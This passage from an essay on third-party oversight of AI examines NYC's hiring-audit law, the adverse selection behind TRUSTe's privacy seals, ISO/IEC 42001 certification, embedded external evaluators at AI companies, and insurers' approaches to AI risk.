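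The city did little to enforce the law at first. It relied on complaints, although applicants rarely know enough to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's December 2025 review. City officials looked at 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the right department.

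The city accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and its enforcement agency now has more money, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). These changes should help with sloppy audits, but they will help less with employers who say the law doesn't apply to them, unless the agency is willing to investigate how those employers actually make decisions.

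Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the software. That helped applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the software were fairer, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

### Why bad websites wanted a seal of approval

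A certificate reduces an audit to something a customer can take in at a glance, such as a logo. In the 2000s thousands of websites displayed privacy seals, and the best-known issuer was TRUSTe. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested sites for junk mail, spyware and scams.

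| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the stricter BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

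The explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people it is least meant for. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while an obscure site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses gains a lot and so has more reason to apply. If the issuer barely checks applicants, it will approve both. A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Here, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

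TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, because the sites paid its fees. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints from the public since 2003 and had not required a single site to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims describe the certification process and could be true even if the seal misled people. Rejecting 12% of applicants isn't enough if dubious sites are especially likely to apply. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor, where Edelman was an adviser, tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules, though visitors who saw the word "trust" probably expected more. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission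 accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and the company settled for $200,000.

The BBBOnLine seal did better, probably because its issuer investigated applicants more thoroughly, but too few sites held it for the difference to be statistically significant. The checks were slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals when it closed the scheme to new applicants.

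### Does ISO/IEC 42001 have the same problem?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal reviews. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Anthropic obtained certificates in 2024 or 2025.

The certificate has some of the weaknesses of a privacy seal. Companies apply voluntarily, and they choose and pay the certifier. Duflo and colleagues mention certification to ISO 14001, the equivalent environmental standard, as one of many markets with this conflict of interest. But the certificate has better safeguards than TRUSTe had. Certifiers examine the company's records, interview its staff, return every year, and usually answer to a national accreditation body. These checks make it harder for a careless company to get certified, so adverse selection should be weaker.

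Buyers could misread a management certificate as evidence that a product is safe. The maker of a pain pump could have excellent, certified risk procedures while its pump gives 10% too much morphine. The certificate covers the company's management, so a hospital would also need test results for the pump.

Researchers could settle whether certified companies have safer AI products by comparing their failure rates with those of uncertified companies, as Edelman did. They would need a service like SiteAdvisor that runs the same tests on every company's AI products. Until then, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has a system for managing AI, but weak evidence that its products are safe.

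### Evaluators inside AI companies

The most ambitious outside oversight of AI developers began in late 2026. Anthropic announced that October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. The company compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

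OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These terms are much better than those of a typical audit. Someone who works inside a company can look for incidents missing from its logs, and the right to publish makes it harder for the company to hide bad findings. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates how independent this arrangement is. Examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or decline to renew their contract.

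| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who sees the findings? | What can follow a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Random assignment | The plant and the regulator | Fines or closure |
| Face-analysis audit | The auditors choose themselves | Everyone, after the companies have had a warning | Bad publicity |
| New York's hiring audits | The employer | Everyone, if the employer accepts that the law applies | Bad publicity and perhaps a discrimination claim |
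| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The AI company | Everyone, apart from redacted material | Mainly bad publicity |

One of Gujarat's reforms, repeating a random sample of tests, would be fairly easy to copy. One of OpenAI's four evaluators could repeat a random fifth of another's tests without notice. If the results differed, readers would know to treat the first report with caution. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because so few organisations have the skills to do this work.

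### Will insurers do better?

An insurer that is too lenient loses money on claims, whereas TRUSTe earned a fee from every site it approved. This is a good reason to want insurers involved, as Shneiderman does. So far, insurers have been moving in two directions.

Some insurers want to avoid covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover.

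Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. It might pay out if a chatbot that used to give correct answers 95% of the time fell to 85%. Before such a policy can be sold, somebody has to test the chatbot and agree in writing what counts as failure. Most guidelines do not achieve this. However, the policy might never pay out for a chatbot that was bad from the start and got no worse.

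Exclusions could also make products safer if customers worry about being uninsured. A hospital that can't insure an AI pain pump may refuse to buy it until the manufacturer produces better evidence. The largest AI developers are less exposed to this pressure, because they can pay ordinary claims themselves and no insurer could cover the worst catastrophes. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve pain pumps and hiring software than the most powerful models.
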